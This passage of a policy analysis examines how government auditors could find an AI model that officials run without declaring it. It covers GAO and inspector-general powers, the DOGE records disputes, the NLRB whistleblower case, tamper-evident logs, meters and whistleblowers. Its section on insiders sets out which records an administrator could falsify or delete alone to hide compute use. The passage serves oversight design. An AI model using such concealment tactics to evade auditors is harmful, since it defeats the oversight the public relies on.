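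GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit by certifying that the record falls under a Freedom of Information Act exemption for internal deliberations or law enforcement and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations. The section doesn't prevent the OMB director from doing this when GAO seeks OMB's own records.

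### Inspectors general and the officials who can stop them

An inspector general has stronger rights than GAO, but mostly within one agency. Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives inspectors general timely access to all records and other materials the agency has about its programmes. Another law can limit this access only if it expressly mentions the inspector general. Inspectors general can also subpoena companies for documents, electronic data and physical objects. In case B, they could demand the cloud provider's billing records.

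Inspectors general can't subpoena a federal agency. If their own agency unreasonably refuses a request, they must report this to its head, which won't help if the head ordered the refusal.

An agency's head normally may not stop an audit, according to the Inspector General Act as published by the inspector general's office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Congress made exceptions for departments that handle many secrets. Section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, lets the secretary of defense stop an audit that requires access to intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other information that could seriously threaten national security if disclosed. The inspector general must tell congressional committees about the decision within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give them reasons.

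The CIA's director has a similar power under section 3517 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), but must send the reasons for using it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The attorney general and the secretaries of homeland security and the treasury can also stop some audits that involve sensitive information. The energy secretary can keep certain nuclear and intelligence material from the department's inspector general, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*.

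The IRS is easier to audit than the rest of the Treasury in this respect. PolicyRisk's *Government Organization and Employees* notes that the treasury secretary can't use these powers against the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, whose staff examined the IRS's AI in 2026.

### Who could inspect a classified model

Suppose that the models in all four test cases were classified. A classified system normally counts as a national security system, so the official might no longer have to list the model in the civilian inventory. But auditors' powers don't depend on the inventory. If the agency's head had no special power to stop an audit, auditors with the right clearances could inspect these records:

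| Case | GAO | The agency's inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| A: a server in the agency's data centre | The agency's records of the server | The same |
| B: rented GPUs | The agency's cloud records, and the provider's if a law or an agreement gives GAO access | The agency's cloud records, and the provider's by subpoena |
| C: a contractor using a vendor's model | The agency's contract file, and the companies' records if a law or an agreement gives GAO access | The contract file, and both companies' records by subpoena |
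| D: a 1,000-GPU cluster | The agency's logs, purchase records and meter readings | The same |

The inspector general's advantage over GAO is clearest in case C, where the companies hold most of the evidence. GAO can subpoena a company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see.

At the Defense Department, the secretary could probably stop the inspector general in all four cases. GAO could still demand the department's records, and could sue for them unless an exception applied. At the CIA, the director could stop the inspector general, and a presidential designation would keep GAO out of court. The intelligence committees might then be the only outside body able to ask about the model. The committees would learn that the director had stopped an audit, but only if the inspector general had already decided to begin one.

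### Six agencies and eighteen months

GAO recently used its powers to investigate a question similar to one an auditor of undeclared AI would ask. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that placed small teams in agencies. He ordered agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to unclassified records and systems. Members of Congress asked GAO what the teams could access and whether the agencies had enforced their security rules.

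GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports on six agencies, which GAO audited from March 2025 to September 2026. The SBA and VA did not respond when GAO asked which systems DOGE teams could use or how the agencies protected those systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) gave incomplete answers. NOAA answered questions about access but not about security.

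The four agencies said the teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held data on contracts, grants, staff and finances. GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal information in them or change data, or whether the agencies had enforced their own rules. The Education Department, for example, produced security rules signed by five of its six team members but did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth member's signed copy. The SEC showed that one member had undergone a background check in 2017 but did not confirm that the person had passed.

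*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) gives the agencies' reasons. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The consumer bureau, the SEC and the Education Department cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau also complained of an undue burden on its operations.

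NOAA's argument has some basis in the law. Section 717 of title 31 requires GAO to evaluate a programme when a committee asks, and a ranking member isn't a committee. But the same section directs GAO to evaluate programmes on its own initiative, so GAO could have conducted this audit without any request.

GAO answered that none of the agencies' reasons reduced its right to the records. It said it had routinely obtained such information for earlier security audits, including from these agencies, and had kept it confidential.

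The six agencies were not unusual. MeriTalk reported that in another GAO review of DOGE, auditors asked 25 agencies for records on DOGE staff. Nine supplied them, six said they had no relevant staff, and ten sent no records or sent them too late.

How much an agency tells auditors may depend as much on the subject of the audit as on the agency. SBA officials answered GAO's questions for its May 2026 report on the agency's AI, and VA managers discussed their chatbots with their inspector general. But an agency might not discuss a project that matters to the White House, even if it answers questions about a late inventory.

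### What records revealed at the Treasury

GAO learned much more from the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes payments for most of the government. For GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), published in April, auditors obtained activity logs, records of account privileges, requests for access to the payment systems, and the bureau's forensic analysis of a DOGE employee's laptop. They compared the access supervisors had approved with the access the accounts actually gave, then checked the logs to see what the employee had done.

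The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls GAO examined. It had mistakenly given the employee the ability to change data in one payment system for about a day, although GAO found no sign that he changed anything. He had also sent unencrypted payment information to DOGE staff at another agency without approval. The bureau discovered this only when it examined his laptop after he left, according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds*.

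The Treasury supplied these records while it too faced several lawsuits over DOGE's access, so pending litigation can't fully explain the other agencies' refusals.

The Treasury audit also shows that even auditors with good access can't find information that nobody recorded. A second DOGE employee had no account of his own and asked bureau staff to show him data on their screens. The logs did not link these sessions to him, so the bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems he saw. He did not respond to GAO's attempts to contact him. An official could use a hidden model in the same way, by having a colleague type the prompts.

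Some agencies supply documents but don't let auditors verify them. The Department of Health and Human Services gave GAO many of the documents it wanted for its DOGE work, but withheld screenshots and declined a routine walk-through of its systems. *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*, a Washington Post account carried by the Daily Herald, reported that the department was concerned about differences between what it gave GAO and what it produced in litigation. The department said it had been responsive. In an audit of case A, a similar refusal could leave GAO with a list of servers and no way to see what was running on them.

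### The dismissed inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Eight sued, including those for Defense, VA, Education and the SBA. Three of those four were among the six agencies that GAO later examined.

The government argued that the president did not have to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before dismissing inspectors general. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. Trump could presumably have reinstated them, then given proper notice and dismissed them a month later. The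 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing.

If other courts follow this reasoning, the notice rule will do little to protect an inspector general who is about to find something embarrassing. But dismissing an inspector general doesn't close the office, and the offices at the VA and the SBA both published critical findings about AI in 2026. Those findings concerned chatbots and an unlisted fraud pilot, though, and it is hard to know which investigations an office has decided not to start.

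### The dispute over GAO

GAO's head is harder to remove. The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or a joint resolution. GAO has openly clashed with OMB, partly because GAO rules on whether the administration has unlawfully withheld money Congress appropriated. OMB has refused GAO requests it considers "invasive", and its director, Russell Vought, has questioned whether GAO should exist.

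Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy at OMB, for the permanent post. *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported on 1 December that a Senate committee had approved the nomination. The full Senate had not yet voted, and the Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping Ueland out of a group vote on nominees.

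By law, a bipartisan panel from Congress recommends at least three candidates to lead the GAO to the president. *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the panel spent more than a year on its last search, but this time members had 24 hours to suggest names. Leading Democrats called the process a sham. *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reports that Ueland told senators he was not "a plant" and promised to oversee the administration.

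The choice matters for undeclared AI because, under section 716, the comptroller general decides whether to sue an agency. If the Senate confirms Ueland, a former OMB official will make that decision. The president can't dismiss a comptroller general, which protects the office from White House pressure but would also protect a comptroller general who was reluctant to challenge the White House.

### The case for limiting access

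Some objections to wider access concern secrecy. An adversary who learned how many chips an intelligence agency runs, and when they are busiest, could better guess what the agency can do and when it is preparing an operation. Each additional person who sees such a record could leak it. People who raise these objections argue that the official responsible for an operation is best placed to judge the danger, and Congress partly agreed when it let the defense secretary and the CIA's director stop audits.

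Another argument is that the Constitution lets the president remove appointed officials at will. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, made this argument in a brief supporting one of the dismissed inspectors general, who sided with the president. On this view, voters can hold the president responsible for what officials do only if the president can control them, so an unelected inspector general whom the president can't dismiss would weaken that accountability.

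Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the opposite danger in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The first black box is the AI system, because even its users may not understand how it reaches its results. The second is the secrecy around national security, which keeps outsiders from seeing what the government does. When an agency uses AI behind that secrecy, Congress, the courts and the public have trouble checking whether officials are using the system lawfully and competently. Deeks looks for ways to make the people with access to the secrets ask better questions and answer to others, without proposing to abolish the secrecy.

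An undeclared model makes this problem worse, because the lawyers and inspectors who are cleared to ask about it don't know it exists.

Secrecy is a good reason to restrict which auditors see a record and how they store it, but a weak reason to withhold it from all of them. GAO's staff already face the same penalties for unauthorized disclosure as the agency's own. Many records that could reveal a hidden model are also less sensitive than the files auditors usually read. A monthly total of GPU-hours, for example, contains no prompts, answers or names of informants.

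The argument from presidential control is stronger when an official has acted alone, since the president has good reason to want the model found, but much weaker if the president or an agency's head ordered the deployment. Voters can't judge a decision they don't know about, and an inspector general whom the president can dismiss at will may not tell them. Congress then needs its own auditor, with a practical way to enforce the auditor's requests.

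### Who would read the chip and power data

The Treasury audit shows that GAO staff can work with account privileges, security settings and activity logs. The same skills would be enough for many checks on cases A and B, such as matching a cloud bill to the inventory or searching network logs for a 140-gigabyte download. But the bureau did the forensic analysis of the laptop, and GAO reviewed the results. An auditor who suspected the agency's administrators would need an independent analysis.

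Electrical data would be harder for auditors to use. None of the GAO or inspector general audits described so far used power readings or chip telemetry to work out what a computer was doing. In its 2026 review of federal data centres, GAO examined whether agencies had monitoring tools, which it could judge mainly from documents. To use a current monitor like Kimpson's, auditors would have to fit probes, supervise several days of reference recordings and investigate false alarms. Few audit offices are likely to employ people with that experience.

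Section 406 lets inspectors general pay outside experts by the day and, if they have the money, contract with other agencies or private companies. A small team of engineers shared by several offices would probably make more sense than a separate team in each, since most offices would need it only occasionally.

The law may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. GAO and the inspectors general mainly have a right to records and information that an agency already holds. Neither section 716 nor section 406 mentions fitting a sensor to a power cable or running an auditor's software on an agency's server. If nobody has metered the server in case A, auditors have no reading to demand, and the agency could argue that it doesn't have to let them take one. Congress could settle this by giving auditors an explicit right to install meters and inspect model files.

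## What an insider with administrative access can hide

Even if auditors receive every record they ask for, an official who is hiding a model may control some of those records, either as an administrator or with an administrator's help. A record's reliability therefore depends partly on whether an administrator could falsify it alone, or would need help from a colleague in another office or from someone outside the agency who holds the record.

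### Who controls each record

The table lists who holds each record in the four test cases. Each number is the fewest people, including the administrator, who would have to cooperate to falsify or delete every copy. "None" means the case leaves no record of that kind that would help the agency's auditor.

| Record | Case A: one agency server | Case B: rented GPUs | Case C: contractor using a vendor's model | Case D: 1,000-GPU cluster |
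|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs and chip readings | Administrators: 1 | Administrators: 1 | None | Administrators: 1 |
| Network logs | Administrators: 1 | Administrators: 1 | Contractor: 2 (1 outside) | Administrators: 1 |
| Chip register | Property office: 2 | None | None | Property office: 2 |
| Electricity readings | Building manager, utility: 3 (1 outside) | None | None | Building manager, utility: 3 (1 outside) |
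| Cloud or vendor usage records | None | Finance staff, cloud provider: 3 (1 outside) | Contractor, vendor: 3 (2 outside) | None |
| Contracts and payments | Contracting staff, seller, Treasury: 4 (2 outside) | The same: 4 (2 outside) | The same, with the contractor as seller: 4 (2 outside) | The same: 4 (2 outside) |

These rough counts assume an agency divides its work in the usual way. In a small office, the person who runs the servers may also keep the chip register, so the count for the register falls to one. If a separate security team stores the network logs, the count for the logs rises to two.

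In cases A and D, one administrator controls the records that come closest to showing what the chips did. The records outside that administrator's control show that the agency bought servers and used electricity, and an official can usually explain both. Case B is better for the auditor because the provider's record shows how many hours each GPU server ran, though not why. In case C, the contractor is already taking part, so among those who hold usage records, only the vendor has no reason to hide anything.

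The counts of people needed to falsify a record also matter only if those people are free to refuse. If the head of an agency orders the deployment, the finance and property offices may do as they are told, and a record that takes three employees to falsify is then hardly safer than one that takes a single administrator. Only records held outside the agency still add protection, and even CISA answers to the president, so a log kept there is in separate custody from an agency head but not from the White House.

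### The dispute at the National Labor Relations Board

Since April 2025, a dispute over insiders and missing records has centred on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a small agency that investigates complaints about unfair treatment of workers and unions. The dispute is about access to data, not AI, but it involves much the same records as a search for undeclared AI.

Daniel Berulis, who worked on the agency's cloud systems, described events in March 2025 in a sworn declaration. His lawyers sent it to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, as part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). Berulis said that DOGE staff arrived around 3 March. He said a superior, passing on instructions from someone else, told him by phone that the staff were to have accounts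 with the highest level of access and that nobody was to keep records of creating the accounts.

Such accounts would have had higher-level access than the chief information officer's own. The agency already had more limited accounts that let auditors examine systems without changing anything, but Berulis said that using those instead "was not open to discussion". He also said that his own account did not let him see which accounts the DOGE staff had used or when they were created.

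Over the next two weeks Berulis and his colleagues found a large gap in the records of recently created network resources, and a network monitoring tool that was switched off. They could not obtain logs from the agency's case database for the same period. Several less detailed records survived:

| Surviving record | What Berulis reported | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic | A spike of about 10 gigabytes, with no matching inbound traffic | Which files left, if any, and where they went |
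| Cloud bill | An 8% rise in a month, with no new resources listed | What caused the extra charges |
| Usage figures for the case system | More network output than at any earlier time he could check | Who was using the system |
| Blocked logins | More than 20 attempts from an address in Russia, apparently with a valid password | Who made them, or how they got the password |
| Account records | Two high-level accounts of unknown origin, and the name of another that someone may have deleted | Who created or used them |

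Most of the surviving records were totals, and the logs that would have linked them to a person or a file were missing. Berulis acknowledged that without those logs, nobody could definitively prove what data had left, but he argued that an insider's breach was still a reasonable conclusion from everything he had seen.

The bill is the record most like the ones an auditor would use to find an undeclared model. Berulis suggested that the 8% increase came from someone creating an expensive resource and quickly removing it, or changing existing resources so that they cost more. But a price rise or a busy month could also explain it. Microsoft ran the cloud service and should have more detailed billing records, which an inspector general could subpoena.

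In late March the agency's head of IT security decided the evidence justified a report to CISA's incident response team. Berulis said he and the security head learned in early April of instructions to drop it. He signed his declaration on 14 April.

The agency disputed his account. In NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025), agency spokesman Tim Bearese denied that the agency had given DOGE access or that DOGE had asked for it. He said the agency had investigated Berulis's concerns and found no breach. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the agency had also told its staff there had been "no official contact" with DOGE personnel. A White House spokeswoman said that DOGE's work across the government, including at the NLRB, had been public and transparent, but her statement doesn't settle whether anyone from DOGE was at the agency in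 March.

#### What GAO could check

GAO published its findings in April 2026. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted the agency on 15 April 2025, the day after Berulis signed his declaration. On 16 April the agency agreed to take two General Services Administration employees as its DOGE team until 25 July. The employees asked for access to seven personnel and payroll systems. The agency approved access to two of them and created accounts, but officials said that neither employee ever picked up a laptop.

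GAO examined the sign-in logs of the two employees' main network accounts, which they would have needed to reach the other systems, and found no sign-ins between those dates. It did not examine March, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the NLRB's inspector general, so its findings neither support nor contradict what Berulis said about the weeks before his disclosure.

According to a footnote, the agency deleted the two employees' accounts on the individual systems in August 2025, after the agreements had expired and before GAO asked to observe those systems. GAO therefore could not verify how much access the accounts had given. According to the agency's documents, one account would have let its user create other accounts and purge documents in a personnel records system. The requests for three other systems were only oral, and NLRB staff had no document specifying the level of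 access.

Commentators on both sides have read too much into these findings. Berulis's main claims concern a month that GAO left out, yet RedState's *Months of DOGE Panic, Zero Evidence* (2026) treated the findings as undercutting him. According to the footnote, the deletions kept GAO from checking the accounts' permissions, but the agency had kept the main network accounts and their sign-in logs. A Wired article, quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), overstated the loss when it took the deletions to mean that the records of what DOGE staff had accessed were gone.

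Those logs are limited as evidence because the agency's administrators control them. There is no sign that anyone altered them, but GAO would have needed a copy from elsewhere to detect a change. Checking two known accounts also would not reveal activity under a third.

#### Where the inquiry stands

NPR (2025) confirmed in May 2025 that the NLRB's inspector general was investigating. The Wired article described the investigation as ongoing in July 2026. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists five open investigations at the end of March without naming their subjects.

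The inspector general's office has four auditors, three senior staff and some contractors. It had requested $2.3 million for fiscal 2027, and in December 2025 the agency accepted a $600,000 cut to the office's budget without appealing. The inspector general, Ruth Blevins, objected that she would not be able to maintain sufficient oversight, but reported that the agency had not tried to interfere with her independence. In November 2026 the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee urged the NLRB and other agencies to preserve their records, according to Law360's *House Democrat Urges Labor Agencies To Preserve Records*.

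A routine security audit covering October 2024 to May 2025 helps explain why the records were so sparse. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found that the agency had reached only the first of three required levels of logging and had missed both 2023 deadlines for the others. It had also postponed its annual review of accounts with special privileges. The agency blamed its limited logging on competing priorities, a lack of money and difficulty coordinating the work.

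This makes both versions of what happened in March more plausible. Ordinary neglect could explain the gaps in the logs, but an insider could also have escaped notice more easily at an agency that logged little and had not reviewed its most powerful accounts. The auditors still rated the security programme "effective" and gave its monitoring the highest mark. Berulis also praised the agency's defences against outsiders. He told NPR that it had been looking for threats from outside and had not adapted to threats from within.

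The inspector general's recommendations on logging and on the account review were both still open in March 2026. Two months later, OMB withdrew the logging rules that the inspector general had told the agency to follow, so the agency now has to meet the newer rules.

### Insiders who mined cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer parallel to a hidden model than the NLRB case. Miners run huge numbers of calculations in return for newly issued coins, so an insider who mines on work computers uses the employer's chips and electricity for undeclared work.

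In 2014 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers that the foundation helped to fund at two universities. He mined between $8,000 and $10,000 worth of bitcoin, using more than $150,000 worth of computing. He said he had been running tests, but both universities concluded that he had been mining and had no permission to run tests either. The foundation suspended him from receiving federal funds.

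Three years later the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general announced the sentencing of a former employee who had installed bitcoin software on one of the Board's servers. When the Board confronted him, he denied it and then deleted the software remotely. Forensic examiners still established what he had done, and he pleaded guilty. A court fined him $5,000 and put him on probation for a year.

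In early 2018, an IT contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used its supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency. He made about A$9,400 using computing worth about A$76,000. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-month sentence in 2020, to be served in the community.

The official announcements are much clearer about what investigators confirmed than about what first raised suspicion, so they are not evidence that a power bill or utilisation chart led to these discoveries. The Federal Reserve case does show that an insider who deletes a program may leave enough evidence for an examiner who already knows which server to look at.

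These three cases also can't show how often insiders get caught, because nobody knows how many haven't been. Hidden models may well be harder to find than mining, because a miner earns more by running the chips as hard as possible all day, while an official may ask a hidden model only a few hundred questions a week.

### Are several signals better than one?

An auditor who can't fully trust any one record might hope to get a reliable answer by combining several. Suppose job logs, chip readings and network logs would each reveal a hidden model 60% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three would miss it only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so at least one would reveal it 93.6% of the time.

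It is reasonable to assume that each record has some chance of revealing the model, at least while nobody has altered the records. Multiplying the three chances also assumes that the records fail independently, so that a miss in one doesn't make a miss in the others more likely. But an administrator who falsifies the job log has the means and motive to falsify the other two records.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the administrator falsifies all three records. The chance of finding the model then falls to half of 93.6%, or 46.8%. Doubling the number of records from three to six raises it only to 49.8%, and adding more records under the same administrator could never raise it above 50%.

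Now suppose the auditor goes back to three records and adds one in separate custody, such as a bill that comes straight from the cloud provider. It is a poor signal that reveals the model only 30% of the time, but the administrator can't touch it. The chance of finding the model rises from 46.8% to 62.8%. In general, the chance is

*1 − (1 − s) × (t + (1 − t) × mⁿ)*

where *t* is the chance that the administrator falsifies the internal records, *m* is the chance that an intact internal record misses the model, *n* is the number of internal records, and *s* is the chance that the outside record reveals it.

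The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Once an auditor has two or three records from the same administrator, a weak record from someone else is usually more useful than another strong one from that administrator.

Having different organisations hold the records protects them against tampering, but several records can still fail to reveal the same deployment. A rarely used model will be hard to notice in the electricity meter readings, network logs and cloud bills, even if a different organisation holds each one. A server missing from the chip register may also be missing from the list of machines that the monitoring software covers.

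False alarms have the same problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 unlisted runs, 10 of them hidden, about 15% of the runs flagged by a single test were hidden. If the auditor requires flags from two independent tests of this quality, 8.1 hidden runs and about 2.5 innocent ones remain flagged, so 77% of the flagged runs are hidden. But a busy innocent server may trigger both tests for the same reason. If half of the innocent runs that trigger one test also trigger the other, only 25% of the flagged runs are hidden.

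Berulis wrote that the anomalies he listed might conceivably be unrelated, but that such a coincidence was statistically improbable. That would be fair if they were unrelated, but a single innocent cause, such as one undocumented maintenance job, could have raised the bill, increased the traffic and changed some settings. Berulis asked the developers and security staff, and none of them knew of any work that would explain what he had found. Their answers make an innocent cause less likely but can't exclude one, because he also reported that too many shared administrative accounts at the agency went unaudited.

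A gap in the logs is weak evidence of a hidden run, because honest agencies often lose logs too. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 unlisted runs are hidden and 990 are innocent, and that 90% of the hidden runs and 30% of the innocent ones have gaps in their logs. Then 9 hidden runs and 297 innocent ones would have gaps, so only about 3% of the runs with gaps would be hidden. If better logging reduced the share of innocent runs with gaps to 1%, that figure would rise to about 48%.

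### Logs that show tampering

Agencies can make a log tamper-evident, which means that nobody can change an old entry without leaving a sign. In a common method, the system calculates a hash (a code that changes if the data does) from each new entry and the previous hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash.

An administrator with full control of the system could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes so that the log still looks consistent. To prevent this, the system has to regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control. An auditor who holds the hash from Wednesday can recalculate it from the log and see whether anyone has changed an earlier entry.

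A typical hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of hourly hashes comes to only about 280 kilobytes. In practice nobody can work out the contents of a log from its hash, so an intelligence agency could send hashes to an outside auditor without revealing how many chips it runs or what they do. That may make this the easiest remedy to accept for secret systems.

A hash can show that a log has changed, but it can't restore the original contents or show that an entry was true when the system made it. An administrator who controls the system from the start could record a hidden model's work as a weather simulation, and checking the hashes would show only that the false entry hadn't been changed since.

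### Copies outside the agency

Sending a full copy of each log outside the agency as the system writes it would let an auditor read entries that an administrator later deletes. Agencies currently have to share logs with CISA after a known or suspected breach. By then an insider may have had weeks to alter them, and if someone stops the breach report, as Berulis said happened at the NLRB, the logs may never leave the agency.

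Outside copies would have helped at the NLRB if someone deleted the missing records after the system made them. They would have helped less with the monitoring tool, which recorded nothing while it was off, but they would still have shown exactly when it stopped sending data. An automatic alert could have prompted a call that same day, whereas Berulis's team pieced the events together over several weeks.

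Copying full logs is more expensive and riskier than sending hashes. OMB found that storage alone was too expensive for most agencies under its old rules. A central collection of government logs would also attract spies, and some logs contain personal information. An agency could reduce these problems by sending full copies of only a few kinds of record, such as the creation of accounts, changes to logging settings and monthly GPU-hours, and sending hashes of the rest.

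Who should hold the copies depends on whom the auditor suspects. Another team in the same agency is enough to check on a single administrator. To check on an agency's leaders, the copies have to go to another agency or to a company. If the White House might be involved, GAO or a court would be a better choice.

### Meters and surprise visits

An administrator can't change the readings of an auditor's own power meter through software, though the auditor would need seals and regular checks to protect it. The meter's main weakness is that it measures only the cables it is attached to. In case A, the auditor would have to know about the server before metering it, or meter every rack in the building. The meter would be no use in cases B and C. In case D it would be well worth the effort, since power readings are a good way to recognise large training jobs.

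Surprise inspections can find machines that nobody has metered or registered. An eight-GPU server weighs well over 100 kilograms and has cables to disconnect, so it is hard to remove while an inspector waits at the front desk. Files are much easier to remove, so inspectors who want to check which models a server holds would need to secure it quickly, ideally with help from someone who doesn't report to the server's administrator.

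Inspectors would not have to visit often. If each server room has a 10% chance of a visit in any month, it has a 72% chance of at least one visit within a year. An official planning to run a hidden model there for two years would face a 92% chance of a visit.

All this assumes that the agency lets the inspectors in. The Standing's *Federal agencies refuse records to oversight investigation of DOGE data access* (2026) summarised a Washington Post report that senior officials at the General Services Administration had stopped investigators from examining satellite internet equipment and at least six offices that DOGE had converted into bedrooms. Any warning, including a dispute over entry, also gives people time to hide or remove evidence. Congress would need to state explicitly that inspectors may enter unannounced and require agencies to report every refusal the same day.

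### Whistleblowers

People can notice things that meters and logs don't record. If Berulis is right, the order to create accounts without records came by word of mouth, so even complete, unaltered logs might not have included it. The unexplained traffic and higher bill had led only to an internal review and a report that nobody sent, but his public disclosure prompted an inspector general investigation and a GAO audit, both under way within about a month.

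Everyone who has to help falsify a record could also report it. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. In case A, where the official might need one helper, the chance of a report is 10%. If 20 people know about the training in case D, the chance is 88%. A large secret project is therefore much more likely than a single server to be exposed by a whistleblower. It is also much more likely to show up in electricity and spending records.

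Independence is doubtful here too, because people who see a colleague punished may all keep quiet. Berulis's lawyers said that a week before the disclosure someone taped a threatening note to his door, with photographs of him that seemed to come from a drone. He later sued Elon Musk, who had led DOGE, for defamation. Yona's *Musk, DOGE, and the Whistleblower’s Lawsuit Over Cut Brakes* summarises his claim that Musk spread a false accusation that he had lied, which led someone to cut his car's brake lines. These allegations may frighten potential whistleblowers whether or not Berulis can prove them. If there were a 50% chance that all 20 people in case D were too afraid to speak, the chance of a report would fall from 88% to 44%.

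Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, because most employees see only part of a system. Someone who finds an unlisted model may not know that it appears on a restricted inventory. Investigators need to check a whistleblower's claims against records, preferably ones that neither the whistleblower nor the accused could have changed. At the NLRB, Berulis's disclosure gave investigators specific weeks, accounts and charges to examine, but many of the agency's records for those weeks were already missing.

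Protection therefore has to include a safe place to report as well as a ban on retaliation. An employee who suspects the agency's leaders should be able to go directly to an inspector general or Congress, as federal law generally allows. Reporting a classified model is harder because the employee has to find someone with the right clearance. Contractors and vendors' staff need protection too, since in case C they may be the only people who know the model exists. A report should also trigger an immediate order to preserve the relevant logs, bills and accounts, including copies held by outside companies. GAO began its NLRB audit in April 2025, and the agency deleted the system accounts that August.
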